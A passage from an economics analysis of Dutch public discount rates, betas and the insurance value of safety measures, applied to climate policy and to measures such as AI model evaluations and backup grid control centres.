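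The rate drops after 35 years because of property, which makes up more than half of Dutch households' net wealth. Recent research, mostly on British data, shows that investors require a much lower return on property in the distant future than in the next few decades. Between 35 and 100 years ahead, the required yearly return falls by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. If property were exactly half of household wealth and other returns stayed the same, the return on the whole would fall by 0.5 to 1.25 points. The group lowered the rate by 1 point, acknowledging that no comparable data exist for other assets.

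The choice of 35 years was partly practical. Reliable market figures for the risk-free rate extend to a little over 30 years, and the official Dutch scenarios used to set carbon prices end in 2060. The 35 years start in the first year a project has costs or benefits. A benefit of 1,000 euros 56 years later has a present value of 262 euros under the new rates, compared with 213 euros at a constant 2.8 percent. At 150 years, the present value is about three times as high as at the constant rate.

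The group applied the entire fall in the discount rate to the premium, although its summary of the theory supports a lower risk-free rate and a higher premium, as France adopted in 2013 for the years after 2070. This choice affects the discount rate for any project with a beta other than 1. If the risk-free rate had fallen by 1 point and the premium had stayed at 2.8 points, the discount rate after 35 years would be −1 percent instead of zero at a beta of 0, and 3.2 percent instead of 2.7 at a beta of 1.5. The group called for more research on how to divide the discount rate between the risk-free rate and the premium.

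The finance minister told parliament on 31 October 2025 that the cabinet had adopted all the group's recommendations (Ministerie van Financiën, *Waardering van risico's bij publieke investeringsprojecten*, 2025). Analysts have had to use the new rates since 1 January 2026, although they could use the old rules until 1 April to finish work they had already started. The rates are fixed for five years, but the cabinet will reconsider them sooner if the risk-free rate moves by more than 1.5 percentage points within four years, or if a committee due in 2027 changes its estimates of required returns.

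Few people within government seem to have opposed the change. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Kabinetsreactie werkgroep discontovoet* (2025), a note asking the minister to approve the letter, the working group's advice was unanimous. The group included seven ministries, the central bank, the CPB and the PBL, and had an independent chair.

### Where the beta of 1.5 comes from

Two experts on risk valuation told the 2025 Werkgroep discontovoet that a beta of 1.2 was much too low for congestion benefits. One argued from the theory of option prices. The other pointed out that the congestion benefits in cost-benefit analyses differ greatly between high and low economic growth scenarios.

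The group checked this with ten analyses of road projects, which contained 16 estimates of congestion benefits under the official high-growth and low-growth scenarios. On average, the benefits were 2.7 times as large in the high scenario. The economy grew by 2.0 percent a year in that scenario and by 1.1 percent in the low one, so growth was 1.8 times as high. The group divided 2.7 by 1.8 to get a beta of 1.5. Both experts considered that figure defensible.

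The group's calculation does not match the definition of beta, because it compares the size of the benefits with the economy's growth rate rather than with the economy's size.

Suppose the two scenarios diverge for 25 years. At 2.0 percent a year the economy ends up 64 percent larger than it is today, and at 1.1 percent it ends up 31 percent larger. The high-growth economy is then about 1.25 times the size of the low-growth one, while the congestion benefits are 2.7 times as large. The beta that connects the two figures is the power to which one must raise 1.25 to get 2.7:

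beta = ln 2.7 / ln 1.25 ≈ 4.5

The result depends on how long the scenarios have been diverging. After 50 years the same figures give a beta of 2.2, and they give 1.5 only after about 75 years. The group's method gives 1.5 regardless of the period.

The flaw in the group's method is easier to see with benefits whose beta is known. After 25 years, a benefit with a beta of 1 is 1.25 times as large in the high scenario as in the low one, but the method would give it a beta of about 0.7. A fixed payment is equally large in both scenarios and has a beta of 0, but the method would give 0.55. An emergency stockpile that provides half as much help in the high scenario as in the low one has a beta of about −3, but the method would give 0.28. The method divides one positive number by another, so it can never produce a negative beta and could not identify a benefit that is larger in bad times.

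The group's data suggest that a beta of 1.5 is too low for congestion benefits, unless the scenarios had been diverging for most of a century. They do not prove that 4.5 is right, because the scenarios may differ in other ways that affect traffic, such as population, and ten road projects are a small sample. A single beta also describes these benefits poorly, because they are close to zero until a road fills up and rise steeply afterwards. An earlier Dutch commission calculated a beta of 1.8 to 2.0 for a planned high-speed railway to the east of the country.

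For a road project, 100 euros of travel time saved 30 years from now is worth 29 euros today at the high rate of 4.2 percent. A beta of 4.5 would imply a rate of 12.6 percent, which would reduce that value to about 3 euros.

### Both exceptions count against a project

Both exceptions reduce a project's net value, as the 2025 Werkgroep discontovoet noted. The high rate lowers the present value of 100 euros of congestion benefits in 30 years from 44 euros at the standard rate to 29. The low rate raises the present value of 100 euros of unavoidable upkeep in 30 years from 44 euros to 52. A low beta makes a cost worse, because the country has to pay the full amount even in a slump, when money is scarce.

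The same low beta would be an advantage in a benefit, but the low rate applies only to costs. Since 2020, the Dutch rule has applied the standard rate to all costs and benefits except the two special cases, so a benefit that holds up well or even grows in a recession still gets the standard rate. France, by contrast, publishes a formula that a sponsor could use with a negative beta.

Consider a backup control centre for the electricity grid, for use if a cyberattack or a faulty AI system disables the main one. It costs 650 million euros to build and 20 million a year to maintain, and it is expected to prevent 50 million euros of damage a year for 35 years. The centre has no other use, so its upkeep gets the low rate:

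| Rate for benefits | Rate for upkeep | Net value (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (standard) | 2.8% | 14 |
| 2.8% (standard) | 2.2% (low) | −28 |
| 0% (beta of 0) | 2.2% (low) | 615 |
| −2.8% (beta of −1) | 2.2% (low) | 1,905 |

The second row follows current rules, under which the project fails. The last two rows show what the government's formula would give if the benefits had a beta of 0 or −1. An analyst would still have to prove that the benefits had such a beta, and no Dutch rule explains how to do that for a benefit.

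Under the Dutch rules, analysts must use the low rate for construction, upkeep and necessary replacement, and the high rate for congestion benefits, unless they can justify using the standard rate. Analysts who use the standard rate must also show how much difference it makes.

A defender of the system could reply that the two exceptions cover the cases analysts meet most often, and that a low rate for benefits would invite abuse. Allowing low or negative betas would also cause a technical problem. With a risk-free rate of zero, a constant yearly benefit with a beta of 0 has infinite value if it lasts forever. The 2015 Werkgroep discontovoet noted this problem and recommended a more thorough analysis in such cases.

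In practice, most Dutch analyses cover at most 100 years. At a discount rate of zero, that cut-off would determine the result, because 200 years of benefits would be worth twice as much as 100 years. At a negative rate, the last years would count most. Any rule that allowed low or negative betas for long-lasting benefits would therefore also need to specify the time horizon.

The Dutch system still partly reflects the idea that money matters more in a poorer future. From 2021, analysts who used the high-growth and low-growth scenarios had to repeat their calculations with a rate 0.4 percentage points higher in the high-growth scenario and 0.4 points lower in the low-growth one. Because practitioners thought this test added little, the 2025 group made it optional. It also suggested a margin of 0.6 points, with which a euro of benefit 25 years from now counts for about a third more in the low-growth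 scenario than in the high-growth one.

### Bad times and uninsurable losses

The 2015 Werkgroep discontovoet wrote that a project with a negative beta is more attractive than one with a positive beta, but it gave no example of such a project and no rate for it. The later rules have no category for these projects. The lowest beta in those rules is 0.8, for costs.

The group's summary lists three reasons for valuing a project differently from the standard: an unusual beta, a benefit whose price will rise faster than others, and a risk that is irreversible or that people cannot spread. The group used floods as its example of a risk that people cannot spread, and so wanted a different valuation for deaths from a dyke breach. It also warned that the standard method does not work for some risks that individuals cannot insure. No beta for avoided flood damage would reflect what a flood does to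 the people who live behind the dyke.

Suppose a household consumes 30,000 euros a year, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that financial losses from a flood halve that amount. The expected loss is 15 euros a year. With a gamma of 2, the household would pay about 30 euros a year to remove the risk, twice the expected loss. The extra value does not depend on how the national economy is doing, so no beta would capture it, and the analyst has to include it in the benefit itself.

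Uninsurable risk can also count against a project. The group's other example was education, which exposes people to a risk of their own, whereas a dyke removes one. People cannot insure themselves against a disappointing career, which may be why they require a higher return on their studies.

Under the Dutch rules before 2015, analysts discounted irreversible external effects, such as permanent damage to nature, at 4 percent instead of 5.5. This raised the present value of 100 euros of avoided damage in 30 years from 20 to 31 euros, which could favour prevention. The 2015 group abolished the lower rate. It agreed that irreversible harm can matter a great deal, but thought a general adjustment to the discount rate could not express this well. It recommended extra caution in the decision itself, including comparing the project with postponing it or building it in stages.

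Its advice on a different valuation for flood deaths did not lead to a separate rate either. The 2020 and 2025 reports use dykes as an example of investments with unavoidable costs. A Dutch analyst today would normally discount the upkeep of a dyke at 2.2 percent for the first 35 years, and the damage it prevents at 2.8 percent.

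## The view that safety measures are insurance and deserve a very low rate

Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back, because the payout arrives when the house is gone and money is scarce. Supporters of a very low discount rate for safety measures apply the same reasoning to a whole country. They argue that a measure that pays off in a national disaster is worth more than its expected benefit, so the government should require a lower return from it than from a motorway.

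Economists developed this argument for energy and climate policy, but it would apply equally to a backup system that keeps hospitals running after an AI system has disabled the electricity grid.

### What a euro is worth in a disaster

Suppose that in some future year there is a 2 percent chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption but leaves people alive to receive help. Otherwise, consumption is the same as today. With a gamma of 2, a euro delivered in the disaster is worth four times as much as a euro in a normal year.

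A euro that is certain to arrive, and so is discounted at the risk-free rate, is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.06 normal euros on average. A euro that arrives only in the disaster is therefore worth 4 ÷ 1.06, or about 3.8, times as much.

A state-by-state valuation of four projects gives the following values:

| Project | Benefit in the disaster, if 100 in a normal year | Value of one expected euro |
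|---|---|---|
| Toll road (beta of 1) | 50 | 1.03 |
| Fixed payment (beta of 0) | 100 | 1.06 |
| Stockpile with a beta of −1 | 200 | 1.12 |
| Help that arrives only in the disaster | – | 4.00 |

A beta of −1 raises the stockpile's value surprisingly little. The stockpile provides twice as much help in the disaster as in a normal year, but a normal year is 49 times as likely, so 96 percent of its expected help arrives when nobody is short of money. A measure is worth 3.8 times a certain payment only if it provides almost all its help in the disaster.

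### The argument in climate economics

The insurance argument dates back at least to 1982, when the economist Robert Lind wrote that energy research might pay off best when other investments do badly (quoted in Sandsmark and Vennemo, 2007, *A portfolio approach to climate investments*). Lind concluded that a government that includes this insurance effect in its discount rate should set it below the risk-free rate. Howarth (2003), in *Discounting and Uncertainty in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, objected to the common practice of discounting climate benefits at the return on company shares, because that return is mostly a risk premium and climate policy reduces risk. He proposed using the risk-free rate, which he put between 0 and 2.6 percent, and adding the value of the reduced risk to the benefits.

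Sandsmark and Vennemo asked how far below the risk-free rate the argument leads. In their model, a society divides its savings between a safe asset, ordinary capital and climate investments. Climate investments have a negative beta, because they pay off most when climate damage has made the society poor. They also make severe damage less likely, which gives a second reason to accept a low return:

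required return = risk-free rate + beta × risk premium − gain in expected consumption from less likely damage

The last term is the percentage by which an extra unit of climate investment raises expected consumption through this second channel. With a safe return of 1 percent, a return of 7 percent on ordinary investments and 2.5°C of warming, the model gives a required return of 0.78 percent, which is 0.22 percentage points below the safe return. The negative beta of −0.0008 accounts for less than 0.005 points of that reduction, and nearly all the rest comes from making damage less likely. The model assumes that this effect is one of the largest its authors thought conceivable.

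A discount rate 0.22 points below the risk-free rate raises the present value of a benefit in 30 years by only about 7 percent. Lowering the discount rate from 7 percent to the risk-free 1 percent multiplies that value by more than five. In this model, the case for climate investment depends mainly on removing the risk premium, and the insurance effect adds little.

The model gives such a small insurance effect partly because even very large spending barely changes the temperature. It also assumes that consumption follows a bell curve, so the formula cannot represent a 2 percent chance that consumption halves.

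In *Rare Disasters, Tail-Hedged Investments, and Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates* (2012), Martin Weitzman calls a project tail-hedged if its expected benefit stays positive as consumption falls towards zero, and tail-exposed if its expected benefit also falls to zero. A toll road is tail-exposed, while a food stockpile is tail-hedged if people can still reach it.

Weitzman (2013), in *Tail-Hedge Discounting and the Social Cost of Carbon*, splits a project's benefits into a part that moves with the economy and a part that is independent of it. He discounts the first at 7 percent and the second at 1 percent, then adds the results. If the two parts are equal, the combined rate is 4 percent for the near future, 2.3 percent for a benefit 50 years away and 1.7 percent for one a century away. The combined rate approaches the 1 percent risk-free rate because, over a long period, discounting at 7 percent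 removes nearly all of the first part's value and leaves mostly the independent part.

In 2010 the US government used a constant rate of 3 percent and put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at 21 dollars. With a rate that starts at 3 percent and falls as Weitzman describes, the same models gave 183 dollars.

The effect is smaller with Dutch rates but still substantial. Suppose half of a 100-euro benefit a century from now follows the economy and the other half is independent of it. With a beta of 0.5, the official formula gives a rate of 1.4 percent for 35 years and 0.9 percent afterwards, and so a present value of 34 euros. Discounting the halves separately gives 56 euros.

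Weitzman's combined rate never falls below the risk-free rate, because his insurance component pays the same on average in good times and bad. In the example with the 2 percent disaster, that component corresponds to the fixed payment, worth 1.06, not to the help worth 4. His 2012 paper sets aside projects with a beta of zero or less, because the case for a low rate is "almost too easy" to make for them.

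He also thought nobody could say what share of the benefits of climate policy rises and falls with the economy, and suggested starting the discussion at one half. If economic growth itself drives the damage, the share is high and the insurance argument is much weaker.

### Turning the weight into a rate

A government that wants to express the factor of 3.8 as a discount rate has to spread it over the years of waiting. With continuous compounding, the convention in much of the theory, the rate has to fall below the risk-free rate by

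ln(3.8) ÷ years until the disaster

That is about 4.4 points a year if the disaster is 30 years away and about 27 points a year if it is 5 years away. With the Dutch risk-free rate of zero, these convert to yearly discount rates of −4.3 and −23 percent.

No single beta produces both. At the current Dutch premium of 2.8 points, beta would have to be about −1.5 for the disaster in 30 years and −8.3 for the one in 5 years. The formula adds the premium for every year of waiting, because uncertainty about the size of the economy builds up over time. But the value of a euro in the disaster depends on how poor people are then, and halved consumption makes them equally poor whether the disaster comes in 5 years or in 30.

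With a risk-free rate of zero, 100 euros of expected help that arrives only in the disaster have these present values:

| Method | Disaster in 5 years | Disaster in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch standard rate, 2.8% | 87 | 44 |
| Formula with a beta of −1, −2.8% | 115 | 234 |
| State-by-state valuation | 377 | 377 |

The standard rate undervalues the help by a factor of four at 5 years and almost nine at 30 years. A beta of −1 only partly corrects this error, and it makes the value of the help depend on the date for no good reason. The Gollier report's beta estimate of −0.24 for health would hardly change the result.

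The factor also depends on how likely the disaster is. If the chance were 20 percent instead of 2, a certain euro would be worth 1.6 normal euros, and a euro of help in the disaster would be worth 2.5 times as much as a certain euro. As the disaster becomes more likely, a certain euro becomes more valuable, so help that arrives only in the disaster has a smaller advantage over it.

### Relief and prevention

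So far the example has concerned help after a disaster. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished two ways to deal with a danger besides buying insurance. Self-insurance reduces the loss if the event happens, as a sprinkler does in a fire. Self-protection makes the event less likely, as safer wiring does. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* applies the distinction to countries and their security, including the case where no market insurance is available. Relief measures are self-insurance, and prevention measures are self-protection.

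The factor of 4 applies to a small relief measure that gives a little extra to people who have only half their usual consumption. Prevention saves the whole missing half. The first euros it saves are worth four normal euros each, but the last ones bring people from just below their usual consumption back up to it, so they are worth about one each.

The average is easy to work out. At a gamma of 2, the welfare from consumption c is −1/c, if usual consumption is 1. Losing a share L of consumption reduces welfare by

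1/(1 − L) − 1 = L/(1 − L)

Dividing by the consumption lost, L, gives the value of each euro that prevention saves:

1/(1 − L)

A Dutch household that could lose half its consumption in a flood would pay about twice its expected loss to remove the danger. Preventing the disaster is likewise worth twice the expected consumption saved, or about 1.9 times as much as the same sum paid with certainty.

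A large relief measure falls between the two. If it reduces the loss from L to M, each euro of consumption saved is worth 1/((1 − L)(1 − M)). A stockpile that raises consumption in the disaster from one half to three quarters of its usual level is worth 2.7 times the consumption it provides. If it replaced the entire loss, the factor would be 2, the same as for prevention.

The severity of the disaster matters most in these formulas. Barro (2013), in *Environmental Protection, Rare Disasters, and Discount Rates*, counts 185 episodes in 40 countries since 1870 in which output per head fell by at least 10 percent. The average fall was 21 percent and the largest was 74 percent. Most came from wars and depressions, and none came from a natural or environmental disaster.

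| Loss of consumption | Small relief measure | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the smallest disaster Barro counts) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 21% (his average) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 74% (his largest) | 14.8 | 3.8 |

A halving of consumption is an extreme case, although several countries suffered worse in the world wars. For a disaster of average size, the insurance argument justifies adding 60 percent to the value of relief and 27 percent to the value of prevention. The argument is stronger at a higher gamma, and Barro considers a gamma of 3 to 3.5 necessary to explain the return on shares. At a gamma of 3, a halving of consumption multiplies the value of relief by 8 and the value of prevention by 3.

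In Barro's model, a government spends a share of national output to reduce the yearly probability of an environmental disaster. Each extra percent of output spent lowers the remaining probability by the same proportion, so the probability never reaches zero. He quotes an earlier paper in which Weitzman described climate policy as a question of "how much insurance to buy to offset the small chance of a ruinous catastrophe".

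In this model, a low discount rate is a poor guide to how much a government should spend on prevention. If the rate is low because people are patient, the best level of spending is higher. But if it is low because people mind risk less, or because disasters are smaller, removing the danger is worth less and the best level of spending is usually lower.

How much a government should spend also depends on the probability of an environmental disaster without any spending and on how much spending reduces that probability. Barro could not determine either figure. If their product is below a critical value, the government should spend nothing. In the example with the 2 percent disaster and a loss that lasts one year, spending 1 percent of that year's consumption on prevention breaks even if it lowers the probability from 2 to 1 percent. If it lowers the probability only to 1.5 percent, the money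 is better spent elsewhere.

### Which AI measures the argument covers

Before an AI model is released, its developer or a government institute can test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into protected computer systems, and delay or restrict the release if the results are bad. These evaluations are a form of prevention, as are security measures that protect a model's files from theft and stop the model from reaching systems it has no permission to use.

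Fallback systems are a form of relief. They include manual controls in a power station, a payment system that works without the main network, and stocks of food and fuel. They qualify for a very low rate only if they are tail-hedged in Weitzman's sense, meaning that they still provide benefits in a disaster. A backup that runs the same software as the system it replaces may fail at the same time, and would then help with ordinary breakdowns but not with the disaster.

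Incident response is harder to classify. A team that restores the electricity supply after weeks of blackout helps people who are already poor, so the benefit counts as relief. If the same team isolates a faulty system within an hour, consumption never falls, and the benefit counts as prevention. Something has gone wrong in both cases, so the classification depends on whether consumption has already collapsed when the benefit arrives. Climate economists face the same difficulty. Sandsmark and Vennemo treat collecting methane from landfills as self-insurance because it is useful only if warming proves harmful, although other economists class any reduction in emissions as self-protection.

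For a disaster that halves consumption, with a probability of 2 percent, a gamma of 2 and the benefit compared with a certain payment of the same expected size, the factors are:

| AI measure | Effect in the example | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations before release, security | Lower the probability of the disaster | 1.9 |
| Incident response that stops the disaster early | Keeps consumption from falling | 1.9 |
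| Large fallback system | Raises consumption in the disaster from a half to three quarters | 2.5 |
| Small fallback system, repairs after the collapse | Adds a little to halved consumption | 3.8 |

The factor of 1.9 for prevention is equivalent to a discount rate about 2 percentage points below the risk-free rate if the disaster is 30 years away, and 13 points below it if the disaster is 5 years away.

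For prevention, the insurance correction matters less than how well the measure works. Take a country of 10 million people who each consume 30,000 euros a year. A disaster that halves their consumption for a year costs 150 billion euros. If an evaluation programme lowers the probability from 2 to 1.99 percent, it saves an expected 15 million euros of consumption, or about 30 million after the insurance correction. If it lowers the probability only to 1.999 percent, the figures are 1.5 and 3 million. Nobody can measure such small changes in probability, so analysts could easily disagree about the benefit by a factor of ten, while the insurance correction changes it only by a factor of two.

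Relief measures are easier to assess because engineers can test whether a backup works and estimate what it would supply. But some of their benefits usually come in ordinary years, and the factor of 3.8 does not apply to those.

The backup control centre for the Dutch grid illustrates this. It prevents an expected 50 million euros of damage a year for 35 years, but has a net value of −28 million euros under the current rules. Suppose that each year has a 2 percent chance of the disaster that halves consumption, and that a tenth of the centre's expected benefit, 5 million euros a year, falls in the disaster. The centre would then supply 250 million euros of help in a disaster year. If the analyst values this tenth state by state, with a risk-free rate of zero, and leaves the rest at the standard rate, the net value rises to about 520 million euros. The centre would break even if half a percent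 of its expected benefit fell in the disaster.

With a 21 percent fall in consumption, the average in Barro's data, the net value would be about 140 million euros. The improvement comes from discounting the tenth at the risk-free rate instead of 2.8 percent, which raises its value by about 58 percent, and from the greater value of help in the disaster, which raises it by about another 58 percent.

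## The view that benefits grow with the economy and deserve an ordinary rate

A week without electricity does more economic damage in a rich country than in a poor one, because more production stops and people lose more consumption. The damage also grows as a country gets richer. If an economy doubles in size by 2060, a disaster that destroys a tenth of it will destroy twice as much as it would today, and preventing it will be worth twice as much. On this view, the benefits of prevention rise with the economy just as toll revenue does, and a government should discount them at the rate for a beta of 1.

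People who hold this view can accept that a euro is worth more in a disaster, but they disagree with proponents of the insurance argument about where an analyst should count the extra value.

### Why a proportional loss gives a beta of 1

Let C be the amount a country would consume in some future year without a disaster, L the share of it that the disaster would destroy, and Δp the amount by which a measure lowers the disaster's probability. The measure then saves, on average, consumption of

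Δp × L × C

If C turns out 1 percent higher while L and Δp stay the same, the benefit is also 1 percent higher, which is what a beta of 1 means.

Adding the insurance value does not change this. At a gamma of 2, each euro of consumption that prevention saves is worth 1/(1 − L) normal euros, so the full benefit is

Δp × L × C × 1/(1 − L)

The multiplier depends on how severe the disaster is, but not on how large the economy is. Changing gamma changes the multiplier, but C still appears only once.

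For example, the evaluation programme that lowers the probability of a 50 percent fall in consumption from 2 to 1.99 percent is worth about 30 million euros with the multiplier, or 30.3 million if the economy is 1 percent larger.

The multiplier should therefore be applied to the size of the benefit, where it is correct whatever the date of the disaster. A discount rate that included the multiplier would have to vary with that date. Once the multiplier is in the benefit, the discount rate only has to account for waiting and for uncertainty about how large the economy will be.

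The multiplier can also account for uncertainty about the severity of the disaster. Suppose the disaster is equally likely to destroy 30 or 70 percent of consumption. The average loss is still 50 percent, but the multiplier rises from 2 to about 2.8 because the worse case gets much more weight.

The weak point of the derivation is the assumption that L stays the same as the economy grows. Beta is above 1 if richer countries depend more on vulnerable networks, because L then rises with consumption, and below 1 if they protect themselves better, because L then falls. A disaster that destroys a fixed amount, such as a particular group of power stations, gives a beta of 0. The number of deaths in a disaster need not grow with income, but the amount a society will pay to prevent a death usually does. If that amount rises in proportion to income, beta is again 1.

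The argument also fits prevention better than relief. A fixed stockpile of food provides the same help however large the economy becomes. A backup grid has a beta near 1 only if its owner enlarges it as demand for electricity grows, which also raises its costs.

### Uncertain growth against uncertain damage

Climate economists have studied the same question in more detail. Sandsmark and Vennemo found a negative beta for climate policy, in a model where the only uncertainty is how much damage warming does. William Nordhaus found the opposite in simulations published in 2011. The futures with the most warming were richer on average, because fast growth had led to high emissions.

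Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018), in *The climate beta*, combined the two effects. In the simple version of their model, warming is proportional to all past emissions, emissions are proportional to output, and damage rises with warming to the power k. A project removes a small amount of emissions, and its benefit is the damage avoided. If damage destroys a share D of output and only economic growth is uncertain, then

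β ≈ k(1 − D) / (1 − (k + 1)D)

For small losses, beta is close to k. With k at 2 and a loss of 5 percent, beta is 2.24. Growth raises the benefit in two ways. A larger economy has more output to lose, and it also emits more, so each extra tonne does more harm if k is above 1. If damage is instead a fixed sum for a given amount of warming, only the emissions effect remains, and beta in the same example falls to 1.06.

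If growth is certain and only the severity of the damage is uncertain, the formula becomes

β ≈ −(1 − D) / D

At a loss of 5 percent, this is −19. The figure is so large because severity changes the benefit much more than it changes consumption. If the loss is 5.05 percent instead of 5, the benefit of preventing it is 1 percent larger, but consumption is only about 0.05 percent lower.

In reality both are uncertain. If they are independent and damage is proportional to output, combining the two cases gives a rough formula:

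β ≈ (G − aS) / (G + a²S), where a = D / (1 − D)

G is the variance of the logarithm of output, and S is the variance of the logarithm of severity. When the loss is 1 percent of output, a is about 0.01, so severity has little effect on beta, which stays close to 1. When the loss is half of output, a is 1, and beta is zero if growth and severity are equally uncertain.

### The estimated climate beta

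For their estimates, Dietz and colleagues used a modified version of DICE, Nordhaus's model. They drew 50,000 possible futures, varying ten inputs, and ran each with and without one billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2015. For each later year, they measured how the benefit of removing those emissions varied with consumption across the futures. They based the uncertainty about productivity on American and British data from 1820 to 2010.

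The table gives their estimates for a world with little climate policy. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

| Year | Only productivity shocks uncertain | Productivity shocks and climate sensitivity | All ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2065 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| 2115 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 2165 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
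| 2215 | 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

Growth has the larger effect on beta for about a century. After that, warming is severe enough that uncertainty about the climate and its damage lowers beta. With deep emission cuts, beta stays between 0.9 and 1 throughout because the damage is smaller.

Most of the other inputs barely changed beta when the economists added them to the productivity shocks one at a time. These included population, the cost of clean technology, how fast the economy's emissions fall, and even the long-run trend in productivity. Uncertainty about damage at moderate warming lowered beta slightly, and uncertainty about damage at high warming raised it to at most 1.10.

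Damage in DICE rises at least with the square of warming, which would push the estimate from productivity shocks alone above 1.05. This effect is probably offset because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet less when the atmosphere already contains a lot of it. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a richer world loses the same share of its output. Dietz and colleagues let that assumption vary around proportionality, relying on a single study that used another climate model, and they call the evidence very thin.

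Another difficulty is the risk premium. With a gamma of 2, the variation in growth in the economists' simulations justifies a premium of only 0.2 points, so a beta of 1 would hardly affect the discount rate. They prefer the premium in American financial markets, about 5 points, and conclude that climate benefits need a fairly high rate. But if investors demand 5 points because they fear wars and depressions, the relevant beta is the one during a collapse. A beta estimated as a slope across 50,000 simulated futures mostly reflects ordinary differences in growth. The economists concede that extreme risks would require a new concept of beta.

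This objection is weaker for measures that prevent a loss proportional to the size of the economy. If a war shrinks the economy by a fifth, the amount an AI disaster could destroy also shrinks by a fifth, so beta is 1 in a collapse as well as in a normal year.

In models where the climate can shift abruptly, avoiding emissions again looks like insurance. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) examines such a shift under 2,430 combinations of assumptions. Under the most pessimistic description of the shift, a ton of carbon does damage worth 568 dollars today. Raising the risk aversion parameter to 20 increases that figure to 817 dollars. If avoiding emissions mainly added to people's risks, greater risk aversion should lower the value of avoiding them.

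Analysts can also avoid choosing a beta. In *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), each simulated future has its own discount rates, based on its growth. A future with fast growth has larger damage and a higher rate, so the calculation includes the link between damage and growth without a separate premium.

### Why a higher beta need not lower the value

A higher beta raises the discount rate, but it also means that the expected benefit grows faster. Suppose a measure would prevent damage 30 years from now that would be worth 100 euros in today's economy. If the damage grows with consumption, at 1.8 percent a year, the benefit will be 171 euros. The table gives present values under the Dutch rates and under the Ramsey example from the 2025 report of the Werkgroep discontovoet, where average growth is 1.86 percent and the benefit reaches 174 euros.

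| Rates | Discount rate | Benefit stays at 100 | Benefit grows with the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, beta of 0 | 0% | 100 | 171 |
| Dutch, beta of 1 | 2.8% | 44 | 75 |
| Ramsey example, beta of 0 | 3.34% | 37 | 65 |
| Ramsey example, beta of 1 | 3.60% | 35 | 60 |

The constant benefit has a beta of 0 and the growing one a beta of 1, so the correct comparison under the Dutch rates is between 100 euros for the constant benefit and 75 euros for the growing one. A beta of 1 reduces the measure's value by a quarter, not by more than half. In the Ramsey example, the correct comparison is between 37 and 60 euros, so the measure with the higher beta is worth more.

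The common error is to combine the rate for a beta of 1 with a constant benefit, which gives 44 euros under the Dutch rates. That rate adjusts for the benefit rising and falling with the economy, but the constant benefit leaves out the growth that comes with it. Dietz and colleagues warn against this error in climate policy. The opposite error, discounting a growing benefit at the risk-free rate, gives 171 euros.

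The first error grows with time. After year 35, the Dutch standard rate is 1.8 percent, the same as growth in the example, so a growing benefit keeps a present value of 71 euros however much later it arrives. The present value of a benefit held at 100 euros falls to 24 euros at 60 years and 12 euros at 100 years.

The French guide reduces the danger by giving a formula for growth in benefits alongside the formula for the rate. The Dutch discount rate has covered only time and risk since 2021, and analysts themselves have to put expected changes in scarcity into the amounts they discount. A project such as a new road usually comes with traffic forecasts that already reflect growth, but a safety measure may come with only one estimate of damage in today's economy.

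The backup control centre for the Dutch grid has a net value of −28 million euros under the current rules, assuming that the yearly damage it prevents stays constant. If that damage grows by 1.8 percent a year, the net value is about 340 million with constant upkeep, or about 170 million if upkeep grows at the same rate. That rate is optimistic for the Netherlands, where the CPB has projected long-run growth of 0.93 percent per person. If the prevented damage grows at 0.93 percent and upkeep stays constant, the net value is about 145 million. The net value is positive in all three growth cases without any insurance correction.

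### When the discounting effect wins

Whether a higher beta raises or lowers a measure's value depends on growth and the risk premium. Combining the formulas for the discount rate and the expected benefit shows that the value rises with beta if

μ + βσ² > risk premium

Here μ is median growth and σ² is the variance of growth, as in the Ramsey rule. The condition holds in the Ramsey example, where 1.8 percent plus a small addition is far above the premium of 0.26 points. With the Dutch premium of 2.8 points, it fails at a beta of 1.

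Dietz and colleagues conclude that almost every project, including cutting emissions, gains value as its beta rises. They use American growth of 2 percent with a standard deviation of 4 percent, and a gamma of 2 or 10. Even a gamma of 10 gives a premium of only 1.6 points. At that premium, a benefit in 30 years with a beta of 1 is worth about 15 percent more than one with a beta of 0. But at the market premium of 5 points, which the same article recommends for discounting, the benefit with a beta of 1 is worth less than half as much as the other. The claims that climate benefits deserve a high discount rate and that a high beta makes them more valuable therefore rest on different premiums.

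The French formulas give a mixed result. A benefit that would be 100 euros in today's economy and arrives in 30 years has these present values:

| Beta | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present value (euros) | 103 | 70 | 63 | 73 |

As beta increases, the value falls until beta is just below 1 and then rises, because the expected growth of the benefit includes a term in beta squared. If a French sponsor replaces a beta of 0 with the default of 1 and counts the growth correctly, the value falls by only about a tenth.

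### How far the climate comparison applies to AI

An AI disaster that disables payment systems or electricity supply would, like climate damage, probably destroy more in a larger economy. That is enough to give a measure's benefits a beta of about 1 if growth changes neither the share destroyed nor the measure's effect on the probability of disaster. The second channel in the climate models does not automatically apply to AI. Emissions rise with output for well-understood physical and industrial reasons, but how economic growth affects the danger from AI is disputed.

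Climate economists also mostly work with losses of only a few percent of output, where uncertainty about severity hardly affects beta for a century. If an AI disaster could halve consumption, uncertainty about its severity matters as much as uncertainty about growth. An analyst can still use a beta of 1 if the multiplier accounts for severity. Leaving severity out of both the discount rate and the benefit would undervalue prevention.

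The biggest difference from climate policy may be timing. The climate beta matters because climate benefits arrive over a century or more, and a premium adds up over that time. If an AI disaster is 5 years away, a benefit with a beta of 0 is worth 100 euros under the Dutch rates, and one with a beta of 1 that grows by 1.8 percent a year is worth 95 euros. The choice of beta changes the value by 5 percent, while the multiplier for a halving of consumption doubles it.

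## The view that risk belongs in the benefits and not in the rate

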